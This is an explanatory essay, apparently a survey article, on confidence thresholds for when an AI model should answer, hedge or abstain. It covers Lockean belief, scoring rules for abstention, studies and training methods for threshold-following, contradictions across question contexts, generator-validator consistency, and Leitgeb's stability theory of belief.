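|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper has two slips that could mislead someone implementing the rule. It lists the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would have a higher expected score than abstaining at any credence above two thirds. The paper also states that the ideal model outputs "I don't know" when its probability of being correct is greater than the target, but "greater" should be "less".

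In the 2026 version, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier scores, so the threshold is the same. Kalai and colleagues find the reward for abstaining easier to understand: if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it makes sense to guess only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

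The right penalty depends on how people use the answer. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but inventing the weight limit of a lift could injure someone. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can guess in a quiz and abstain in a safety check. It can also give a less specific answer instead of none, since the goal is the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. With credences of 0.48 in a database fault and 0.27 in a network fault, the outage assistant can't name one cause at a target of 0.7, but it can say that the cause was the database or the network, because its credence in that is 0.75.

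### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, at first requiring them to choose one of four answers. The researchers measured confidence from each model's probabilities for the answer tokens, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, mainly where its earlier confidence had been low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. This figure is an implicit threshold, but it partly reflects the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and advice to play safe.

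Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing these towards a pattern associated with high confidence reduced abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and pushing them in the opposite direction raised it to 66.5%. Something in the activations therefore causes the model to answer or abstain. This may not be confidence in the answer, because the pattern came from the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option. Strengthening the pattern may work partly by making the abstention option less likely.

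The experiment then varied an instructed threshold from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction closely. Ignoring a small correction for the difficulty of the question, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. If it had followed the instruction, the two would have been equal. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time with a threshold of only about 46%. By the same formula, even complete confidence would not make it answer more often than not when the threshold was 90%.

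The factor of 1.80 means that one extra point of confidence offset 1.8 points of threshold. The factor was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, so Gemma appears to give its own confidence too little weight relative to the instruction. However, Gemma's factor might have been different with another prompt wording. Gemma hardly ever abstained with the original prompt, so the researchers tested 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

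In all four models, the confidence a model stated in words helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for its token probabilities. Neither measure fully captures what the decision depends on. A statistical fit tends to give an incomplete measure too little weight, which could explain part of Gemma's low factor. It is also harder for a designer to choose which measure to treat as the model's credence, since the model's decisions may rest on a mixture of the two.

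*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) demonstrates that a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following a threshold. Its main sample was 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They answered short factual questions under the 2026 wording of the rule, with and without the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average percentage of 500 questions on which they abstained.

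| Prompt | No target | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the added line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At a target of 0.75, the added line increased abstention by 71 percentage points. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly reduced abstention in both formats. Someone who tested only the added line at 0.75 would have found very cautious models and might have attributed their caution to the target. Abstention at 93% had little room to rise, but it also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models with abstention rates between 38 and 66%.

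Moon also looked for questions that a model declined at one target but answered at a higher one. A model that follows the rule with a fixed credence can't produce that pattern. Without the added line, the pattern occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version. Some of these reversals could occur because stating a target changes the model's credence, and some could be noise.

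One possible explanation is that the models follow the rule but can't accurately estimate how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon gave each model one of its own answers, the probability that it was correct and a target, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model given a probability of 80% should answer at a target of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the target to 1 for following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers without being given the probability, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

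These results come from one researcher's preprint, which tested small models. Smolin and Wilder found that a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, kept close to the thresholds in its instructions. In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models also abstained more as the target rose. According to Moon, however, all four scored worse at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had never answered. The average gain over abstaining is proportional to the accuracy of the answers minus t, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 0.75 target were correct.

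Other experiments suggest that models respond more to being invited to abstain than to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty λ for an error and left them to work out the threshold, λ/(1 + λ). According to Moon's summary, abstention hardly changed with the penalty. In *I-CALM* (2026), which also stated payoffs in the prompt, the reward for abstaining mattered much more than the penalty for errors.

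The designer could have a separate program, rather than the model, compare the probability with the threshold. Moon had the models always answer, asked them whether each answer was correct, and rescaled the probability they gave to "true" using questions with known answers. A program then released only the answers whose rescaled probability exceeded the target. At targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, it released 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. With this method, a higher target never releases more answers, but the method depends on good calibration. When the rescaling used one set of questions and the test used another with more obscure subjects, the program did worse at a target of 0.75 than if it had released nothing.

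### Training a model to follow the target

Training could teach a model to do the comparison itself. An experiment in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put randomly chosen targets in the prompts and rewarded the model by the formula for each target, but the model's decisions remained insensitive to the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training algorithm normalizes rewards. The algorithm samples several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation.

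Suppose half the responses are right, half are wrong and none abstains. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the training signals are 1 and −1. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. The training signals are again 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. It can affect training only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found such groups were rare.

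The paper's method, RLEC, leaves out the division, so the signals in the example become 1 and −1 for the lower target and 5 and −5 for the higher one. Without the division, however, a few questions with high targets could dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a given target by (1 − t)^b, with b rising from 0 to 1 during training. This factor is positive, so it changes the size of the expected gain from answering but not its sign, and the gain is still positive exactly when the credence exceeds t.

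He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematical and general knowledge problems and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect on models trained with three earlier methods, including the one that had failed. They say RLEC is the first method to successfully train a single model for this purpose.

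The model clearly responds to the 90% target, but its average accuracy is only 81%. Even reaching 90% would not show that it follows a Lockean rule. If a model answers nine questions with a credence of 0.99 and a tenth with 0.3, its expected accuracy is about 92%, but the tenth answer is far below the threshold, and the high average does not help an engineer who relies on that answer.

Learned abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain under targets of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 17% of questions at 0.3, a target it had not seen in training, and 31% at the stricter 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

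### Flat claims, hedges and numbers

So far the assistant has had to choose between answering and abstaining. It can also hedge or state a number. Here are three ways to express its credence of 0.8 about the backup:

| Reply | What the engineer learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "The backup completed." | The credence is above the assistant's threshold, if she knows what that is | She treats the matter as settled |
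| "The backup probably completed." | The credence is above one half | She reads "probably" as higher or lower than 0.8 |
| "I'm 80% confident that the backup completed." | The credence is 0.8 | The number misreports the credence |

The probability is the most useful reply when the engineer's stakes differ from those the assistant assumed. Suppose checking the backup means a loss of 1 for her, and wiping the disk without a backup means a loss of 50. At a credence of 0.8, wiping it immediately has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so she should check. She would need a credence above 0.98 to skip the check. If the assistant only asserts the claim, using a threshold of 0.75, she can't tell whether its credence is that high.

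Numerical probabilities can be awkward, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A long report with a percentage in every sentence would be hard to read, and an exact figure can suggest more precision than the assistant has.

Hedges read more naturally than numbers but are vague. Kumaran and colleagues listed ten phrases, each with a probability range, when they asked models to express their confidence in words. "Likely" meant 0.6 to 0.7, and "highly likely" meant 0.8 to 0.9. A reader without the list would probably not guess that "likely" excludes probabilities above 0.7.

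A system with perfectly calibrated credences can therefore still mislead people through its wording. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to 50 claims and 0.95 to another 50, and puts "probably" in front of all 100. Every hedge is appropriate, but the reader can't tell the strong claims from the weak ones. If she assigns each claim their average accuracy, about 0.78, she trusts the first 50 too much and the other 50 too little. Stating all 100 without a hedge would be worse, because she would probably take about 22 false claims as settled.

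The assistant can also mislead by choosing which true statement to report. If its credence that the database was the cause is 0.48, it can truthfully write either "The database is the most likely cause" or "It probably wasn't the database", and where an engineer starts looking may depend on which one they read. Giving all three probabilities would avoid this.

Length and fluency also affect how much people trust an answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the models' confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

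### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules call for honesty about uncertainty but don't set a threshold for asserting a claim. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, any score in between for abstaining fits this ranking. If abstaining scores 0.75, the assistant should say that the backup completed, but if abstaining scores 0.9, it should abstain.

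The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave, also ranked hedged answers in May 2024. The ranking, from best to worst, was a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The spec suggested phrases such as "I think" when the model has a leading guess that could well be wrong.

Adding hedges to the ranking creates two thresholds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the five outcomes score 1, 0.6, 0, −0.9 and −3. Hedging is better than abstaining when 0.6c > 0.9(1 − c), or c > 0.6. A flat claim is better than a hedge when the extra reward for being right outweighs the extra penalty for being wrong:

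0.4c > 2.1(1− c), or c > 0.84.

At a credence of 0.8, a flat claim has an expected score of 0.2 and a hedged one 0.3, so the assistant should say that the backup probably completed. If it could only make a flat claim or stay silent, it should make the flat claim at any credence above 0.75. With these scores, allowing hedges therefore raises the threshold for flat claims and lowers the threshold for saying anything.

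Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution's honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, so they don't cover role-play or a persuasive essay that a user has requested. The rule about conveying confidence also covers the wording of a reply. If the engineer would take "The backup completed" as settling the matter, the rule excludes that reply at a credence of 0.8, even when a confidence target of 0.75 would permit it. But if she has asked for a one-word best guess, "yes" might convey no more confidence than the assistant has.

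## Contradictions between contexts

An engineer on night duty asks an outage assistant, "Which cause do you think it was?", and it answers, "I think it was the database." In the morning her manager asks, "Was it the database or not?", and it answers, "I think it was not." The assistant had read nothing new, and its credence in a database fault was 0.48 both times. Its answers differed only because its thresholds for belief had changed.

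Dorst's two questions about Steve, who holds 480 of the 1,000 lottery tickets, also get contradictory answers. The answer to "Who will win?" is "Steve", but the answer to "Will Steve win or lose?" is "lose". Both answers to the second question carry the same reward and the same penalty, and because the question presupposes an answer, Dorst gives the more probable one.

The manager's question works like the second one, and both of its thresholds fall to just under 0.52. In round numbers, the assistant's thresholds might be:

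| Question | "It was the database" | "It was not the database" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which cause do you think it was?" | 0.47 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| "Was it the database or not?" | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

The thresholds in each row add up to more than 1, as Dorst's Proposition 3 requires, so neither conversation contains a contradiction. But the assistant gave its first answer at a threshold of 0.47 and its second at 0.51. Those add up to 0.98, and Proposition 3 doesn't cover thresholds from different contexts.

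### Whether the contradiction is real

The case for calling this a real contradiction has four premises:

1. *One credence.* The assistant has the same credence in a database fault in both conversations.
2. *Shifting threshold.* The question determines how much credence an answer needs.
3. *Lost context.* An answer doesn't carry with it the question or the threshold that produced it.
4. *Pooling.* Some person or program puts the two answers together.

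If all four hold, somebody ends up with a claim and its denial from a source that never changed its mind.

It is an idealization to assume that a system has the same credence in a claim however it is asked. Li and colleagues found that Jev gave a label an average probability of 0.38 when they asked about it alone, whereas the average must be one third when it chooses among three labels, because the probabilities sum to one. A rise of the same size would take the outage assistant's credence that the database failed from 0.48, when it compares three causes, to about 0.53, when the manager asks about the database alone. It would then tell him that the database did fail. Its two answers would agree, but only because its credences were incoherent. Jev's violations were also concentrated where its answers were uncertain, and 0.48 is close to maximal uncertainty for a yes-or-no question. Other models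 are more coherent. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's credences in a claim and its negation were almost perfectly consistent.

Someone who rejects Shifting threshold can require a credence above one half for every claim in every context. This removes the contradiction, but the engineer who asked where to start looking then learns only that the assistant has no opinion. That is a serious drawback, since the question has a good answer, so the dispute is mostly about Lost context.

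### Belief relative to a question

One reply is that belief is always relative to a question. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) gives a precise version, using a threshold t. A possible answer to the question stays open if the person's credences in all the more probable answers add up to less than t. The person believes that the truth is among the open answers, and believes whatever follows from that.

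For the question about three causes and a threshold of 0.50, the database stays open because nothing is more probable. The network stays open too, since only the database is more probable and 0.48 is below 0.50. The release does not, because the database and the network together have a probability of 0.75. The assistant therefore believes only that it was not the release. Other thresholds give these results:

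| Threshold | "Which of the three was it?" | "Was it the database or not?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | The database | Not the database |
| 0.50 | Not the release | Not the database |
| 0.60 | Not the release | No belief either way |
| 0.80 | No belief | No belief either way |

With the threshold fixed at 0.45, the assistant still gives both of its original answers, because changing the question is enough to change the answer. At thresholds above one half this can't happen, because everything a person believes on this account, relative to any question, has a probability of at least t. But the answers can still lead to an unlikely conclusion when combined. At 0.50 the assistant rules out the release for one person and the database for another. Anyone who hears both answers will conclude that it was the network, which has a probability of 0.27.

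Goodman and Salow compare their account with one by Lin and Kelly, which has no such minimum. On that account, a person rules out an answer when some other answer is more than 1/t times as probable. Suppose a deck is 90% likely to be an ordinary one and 10% likely to consist of 52 aces of spades, and let t be 0.2, so that the ratio must exceed five. For the question "Is the deck fair?", the fair deck is nine times as probable, so the person believes it is fair. If the question also asks which card they will draw, the fair-deck answer splits into 52 answers, each with a probability of about 0.017. The trick deck, at 0.1, is nearly six times as probable as any of them, so the same person now believes the deck is a trick.

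It is plausible that what someone believes depends on the question being considered. In another of Goodman and Salow's examples, someone is about to toss a fair coin 100 times. If the question is how many heads there will be, they can believe that there won't be more than 90. If the question is what the exact sequence will be, every answer is equally probable and they believe nothing about it. They haven't changed their mind between the two questions. Goodman and Salow think that when people say what someone believes, the relevant question is usually the one under discussion. On this view, "I think it was the database" and "I think it was not" can both be true reports, each relative to its own question.

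But "It was the database" is a claim about what failed, not about what the assistant believes. Whether the database failed doesn't depend on what anyone asked, so at most one of "It was the database" and "It was not the database" is true. The question may determine whether the assistant can reasonably make the claim, but it doesn't change what the claim means. A defender could treat the sentence as short for "Of the three, it was most likely the database", which works for people who heard the question. But the incident log has one line for the cause, and the engineer will probably enter "database fault" there, without the question or the words "I think".

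The reply therefore clears the assistant of having irrational beliefs, but someone who reads both claims without their questions still faces a contradiction.

### The condition for consistency

Suppose the assistant makes a claim only if its credence exceeds the threshold for that claim in that context, and suppose its credences are coherent and don't change. It asserts p where the threshold is s, and not-p elsewhere, where the threshold is t. Then P(p) > s and P(not-p) > t, so

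s + t < P(p) + P(not-p) = 1.

The system can therefore assert p in one context and not-p in another only if the two thresholds, s for p and t for not-p, add up to less than 1. When they do, any credence in p between s and 1 − t produces the contradiction. In the outage example, that range is 0.47 to 0.49, which includes the credence of 0.48. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, the range would be 0.3 to 0.5 and would include many more cases.

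To rule out the contradiction in advance, a designer must ensure that the lowest threshold for p in any context and the lowest threshold for not-p in any context add up to at least 1.

The same reasoning covers larger sets. Let p_1, …, p_n be claims that cannot all be true, each made in its own context with its own threshold t_i. As before, their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, but the assistant makes claim i only if its probability of being false is below 1 − t_i. If it makes all n claims, then

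1 ≤ Σ_i (1 − P(p_i)) < Σ_i (1 − t_i).

So if the sum of (1 − t_i) is at most 1, the assistant never makes all n claims. This is the condition already given for unequal thresholds in a single context. It also holds across contexts because the inequality doesn't depend on who asked or when.

The error allowance for claim i, 1 − t_i, is the largest chance of error the designer will tolerate for that claim. To guarantee consistency for every set of coherent credences, the allowances for any inconsistent set of claims must add up to at most 1. If they add up to more than 1, we can construct a counterexample from n mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen. We give each outcome i a probability below 1 − t_i, and these probabilities can still add up to 1 because the allowances add up to more than 1. Claim i is that outcome i won't happen. The credence in each claim then exceeds its threshold,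 but one of the claims must be false.

The three denials about the outage together leave no possible cause, although no two of them contradict each other. Suppose the assistant uses a threshold of 0.7 at night and rules out the network and the release, with 0.73 and 0.75 confidence respectively. In the morning it uses a threshold of 0.5 and rules out the database with 0.52 confidence. The allowances (one minus the threshold for each denial) are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. Raising the morning threshold to 0.6 lowers the total to 1, and the assistant no longer rules out the database.

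Here too, the thresholds need a margin if credences are incoherent. If the credences in p and not-p can add up to 1.05, the lowest thresholds for p and not-p must add up to at least 1.05.

### What consistency costs in silence

For a single claim and its denial, the designer can set minimum thresholds that add up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5, and let the context raise either threshold but never lower it below its minimum. Raising a threshold when stakes are high then can't cause a contradiction. If the engineer mentions customer data and the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the assistant asserts less, but it doesn't start to assert the opposite. Contradictions can arise when the assistant lowers a threshold below its minimum to answer a question like "Which do you think it was?"

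In the outage example, either the engineer or the manager has to go without an answer. If the floor for "It was the database" is 0.47, so that the engineer gets a cause, the floor for the denial must be 0.53, and the assistant tells the manager it can't say. If both floors are 0.5, the manager gets his answer and the engineer doesn't get hers. The problem grows with the number of possible causes. Suppose there were ten, and the assistant were allowed to name a cause at a credence of 0.2. It could then deny that cause only if its credence in the denial were above 0.8, in any context, even when somebody only wanted to know whether it was safe to stop looking there.

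Larger sets leave a smaller allowance for each claim. A designer who wants 1,000 claims to be jointly consistent, whatever their content, must divide a total allowance of 1 among them. An equal division gives each claim a threshold of 0.999. If she lowers the threshold to 0.95 for ten especially useful claims, those ten use half the total, and the other 990 need thresholds of about 0.9995.

She can save a great deal by working out which claims could conflict. If the findings about each of two unrelated outages are consistent, then all the findings are consistent together, so each outage can have its own allowance. This stops working if the assistant also says that at least one of its findings is probably wrong, because that claim depends on all of them.

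### Who needs consistent answers

The contradiction is most obvious and easiest to repair if the engineer asks both questions herself. She can object, and the assistant, which can see both of its answers, can explain that the database is the most likely of the three causes but slightly less likely than the other two combined.

When different people ask, each answer may serve its purpose. The engineer should check the database first, and the manager shouldn't rely on it being the cause. But the answers can cause harm if the manager treats "It was not the database" as settled and tells the engineer to stop the repair. Neither can tell from the other's answer that the assistant was responding to a different question.

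When a system runs as several copies, the copy that talks to the manager may not have access to what another copy told the engineer. Floors still work without communication if every copy applies the same floors and has the same credence. Separate runs of a model on the same text often produce different credences, however, so the floors again need a margin. The copies could instead check a shared record and avoid contradicting it, but then the answers would depend on who asked first. If the manager had asked before the engineer, the record would contain "not the database", and the engineer would not be told a cause.

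A program that combines an assistant's outputs needs the most protection from contradictions, because it can't get clarification from the assistant. It may store "cause: database" in one field and "database at fault: no" in another. Depending on its code, it might then report an error, keep whichever value arrived last, or pass both on.

Designers rarely know where an output will end up, so it seems sensible to assume someone will combine it with others. But if a widely used assistant had to guarantee joint consistency across everything it says, it could say very little. A workable compromise is to prevent direct contradictions everywhere, which the floors do with few drawbacks, and to require joint consistency only among claims that people are likely to read or process together, such as those in one incident report.

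### Retracting a claim or adding to it

The assistant could also keep its low threshold for the engineer and withdraw the claim later. The retraction would have to reach everyone who relied on the claim, including anyone who copied it into a log. It should also explain that the assistant's estimate is unchanged and that the manager's question called for a different standard. Otherwise, "I no longer say it was the database" would suggest new evidence against the database, and the engineer might stop her repair for no reason.

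Including the missing context at the start is usually better. "Of the three causes, the database is the most likely" and "The database is less likely than not to be the cause" are both true of the assistant's credences, and a reader can accept both. Stating the number is even more useful, because "The chance that it was the database is 0.48" is the right answer to both questions, and a program can combine that probability with others instead of treating the answer as certain.

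A vague hedge such as "probably" may not prevent contradictions between contexts. Dorst notes that in the original version of Steve's case, Windschitl and Wells asked whether Steve will "probably" win. If people accept "Steve will probably win" when his chance is 0.48 and his rivals have one ticket each, then "probably" depends on the alternatives in the same way as "I think". An assistant could then say "It was probably the database" in one context and "It probably wasn't the database" in another.

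### When a model rejects its own answer

Language models also contradict themselves when they check their own work. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. They called a model consistent when its answer as a generator matched its judgment as a validator. Because a model that approves everything would otherwise get a perfect score, they sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, or had the model choose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and the open model Alpaca-30B 60%; guessing would give 50%. Training Alpaca on the cases where its two answers agreed raised its consistency to 93%.

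A threshold shift could produce this contradiction without any change of credence. When asked "What caused the outage?", a model with the outage assistant's credences would give the most probable answer, the database. When asked "The database caused the outage, true or false?", the same model would answer "false" because its credence of 0.48 is below the threshold for calling a claim true. If this is the explanation, the answers a model gives and then rejects should mostly be ones it was unsure of. It should also reject every alternative that it considers less probable than the rejected answer.

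A threshold shift doesn't explain the arithmetic example well. ChatGPT presumably gave 15 nearly all of its probability, so it would have needed a threshold close to 1 to reject it. A shift also can't explain failures in the tests where the model had to choose between two options, since that choice depends only on which option is more probable. In one of these tests, GPT-4 read back a text it had generated and had to pick which of two personas was more likely to have written it. It was consistent only 52% of the time. Either it had not written what the prompt asked for or it judged the text differently the second time. The threshold may have played a part in the true-or-false tests, including the arithmetic.

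*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to the underlying probabilities. For many candidate answers, it compares the log-odds that a model would produce the answer with the log-odds that it would say "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. If a model only became stricter when judging answers, all its "yes" scores would fall by about the same amount and the correlation between the two sets of scores would not change, so a low correlation needs another explanation. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about whether one thing is a kind of another, but only 0.19 on trivia questions.

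These correlations don't show that the model's credences changed, however. Gemma accepted that a poodle is a mammal but was unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", probably because "dog" is the more natural word. A model can give a completion a low probability even when it has high credence that the resulting sentence is true. Thresholds that differ from one question to another would also lower the correlations. The olive example is harder to explain, because "fruit" was Gemma's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of", yet it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. A threshold shift could still explain this if "fruit" had a low probability despite being the most likely completion.

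One of the comparisons in *RankAlign* looks very much like a threshold shift. Training Gemma on correct trivia answers, and on "yes" as the verdict for each, raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 64% to almost 100%. The correlation between generator and validator stayed at about 0.19, so the model had become far more likely to say "yes" but ordered the answers no better. The method Rodriguez and colleagues propose trains the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. It raised the trivia correlation to 0.57 but cut the share of correct answers accepted to 40%, so which model looks better depends on the measure used.

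Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something that was supposed to have a certain property and then judged whether it did. Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example with several attributes, including being clearly marked and strategically important, but when asked whether the example had all the attributes, it said no. This may not be inconsistent. If a model has a credence of 0.8 in each of three independent attributes, its credence in all three together is about 0.51. With a threshold of 0.6, it should accept each attribute separately but reject the claim that the example has all three. This doesn't explain other failures, such as when a model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" correct and then chose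 a different option.

Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes. The association held between models but not between concepts within one model, so it rests on only ten models. A low threshold for approval could produce this association, since a lenient validator approves good and bad answers alike and so looks consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated a tendency to say yes from the consistency they wanted to measure.

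*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to separating them, for questions about medical images. Models acted as validators, judging wrong answers from six models without being told the source. Validators were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after a statistical model adjusted for each validator's general leniency and for how easy each model's errors were to accept. General leniency resembles a low threshold. The extra leniency towards their own errors is what a single stable credence would predict, because if a model's credence in a wrong answer was high enough for it to give that answer, its credence should also be high when it checks. However, the experiment concerns errors that models accept, so it doesn't resolve the puzzle of why they reject answers they have just given.

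A good test would need to let models withhold judgment, because a model whose threshold has merely risen should often do that instead of calling its earlier claim false. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) let models answer "I don't know" when they checked truths and lies they had written about films and books. The models were mostly consistent, though none perfectly. Some contradictions have causes that no threshold would explain. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) traces some to models that placed the same event on different dates, or worked out how B relates to A and then gave that as A's relation to B.

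No published study appears to have tested whether a model rejects its own answers because its threshold shifts or because its credence does. The method Smolin and Wilder used for decisions could probably test this. Researchers would ask a model for an answer, then have it judge that answer and several rivals under many prompts with different penalties for error. Threshold shifts would explain the rejections if one credence per answer and one threshold per prompt predicted the verdicts, but not if the model ranked the answers differently when generating than when checking.

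The difference between an unstable credence and a different threshold matters when an assistant reviews its own reports. Suppose the outage assistant writes that the database was the cause, with a credence of 0.48. When asked in a second pass whether this is true, it says no and sends the report back. When asked again for the cause, it names the database again. If the credence is unstable, more training or more evidence may be needed. If only the threshold differs, it is enough to ask in the second pass whether the database is the most likely of the three causes, as in the first.

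## Beliefs that stay above the threshold when the context changes

In the outage example, the assistant's thresholds have changed while its credences have mostly stayed the same, but in practice credences change too. When the engineer pastes in another log line, doubts an answer or just keeps talking, a claim that cleared the threshold an hour ago may no longer clear it. A designer might therefore want the assistant to assert only claims that will stay above the threshold as it learns more. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief is an attempt to identify those claims.

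### Stable sets

Under Leitgeb's main principle, the Humean thesis, someone should believe a proposition if and only if its probability would stay above a stability threshold s, of at least one half, whatever she learned, provided she didn't already disbelieve it. The thesis is named after David Hume, whom some readers credit with the idea that beliefs are steady states of mind.

This looks circular, because what a person disbelieves depends on what she believes. A definition in Mierzewski's *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) avoids the circle. Take a finite list of possibilities and any set S of them. S is stable if

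P(S | E) > s

for every proposition E that has a nonzero probability and is compatible with S. A person's strongest belief, from which all her others follow, has to be a stable set.

To test a set, it is enough to consider the worst news it could face. That news rules out everything in S except its least likely member, and nothing outside S. If the least likely member has probability x and everything outside S has probability y, the credence in S falls to x/(x + y). With s = 0.5, the set is stable exactly when x > y. These are the results for the outage:

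| Claim | Credence | Least likely cause it allows | Everything it excludes | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | No |
| Not the database | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.48 | No |
| Not the network | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.27 | No |
| The database or the network | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.25 | Yes |

Suppose the assistant learns that the database was fine. Its credence in "the database or the network" falls from 0.75 to 0.27/0.52, or about 0.52, which is still above one half. Its credence in "not the database" is 0.52 now, but would fall to 0.27/0.75, or 0.36, if it learned that the release was fine. The assistant therefore doesn't believe "not the database", though a fixed Lockean threshold of one half would require it to.

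These beliefs are consistent and deductively closed, because they are exactly the claims that follow from one claim that could be true. They are also Lockean for a suitable threshold. A claim that doesn't follow from S leaves out at least one member of S, so its probability is at most 1 − x. The probability of S is 1 − y, which is greater because x > y. With a threshold between the two, only the claims that follow from S are believed. In the outage example, the threshold can be from 0.73 to just under 0.75, which is why 0.74 gave a closed set of beliefs earlier.

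The designer chooses s, but the credences then limit which Lockean thresholds she can use. When there are several stable sets, each one contains the next smaller one, and the Humean thesis lets her choose among them. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, both "the first" and "the first or the second" are stable, so a cautious designer can choose the second set, which has a credence of 0.9. Leitgeb's earlier stability rule would require the smaller set. In the outage example, no stable set has a credence between 0.75 and certainty, so a designer who wants a credence of at least 0.9 for every claim gets no claim about the cause.

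After new evidence, the assistant can update its credences and look for the strongest stable set again. After learning that the database was fine, it believes that the network failed, with a credence of only 0.52. It still believes "the database or the network", but the Lockean threshold had to drop from about 0.74 to below 0.52. A stable belief stays above the stability threshold, which may be much lower than the threshold it originally met.

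Mierzewski proves a representation theorem about complete lists of what someone would believe after learning each possible piece of evidence. The theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for some set of credences to produce such a list through the stability rule. In principle, one could therefore check whether a system's beliefs fit the rule without measuring its credences.

The theorem also covers some odd behaviour. If the assistant learned that the network was fine, its credence that the database failed would rise to 0.66, and it would believe that the database failed. If it learned instead that the release was fine, its credence would rise to 0.64, which is also enough for belief. At least one of the two must have been fine, yet the assistant doesn't now believe that the database failed. Reasoning by cases fails here because the cases overlap, as both include every situation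 in which the database failed.

### How the possibilities are divided

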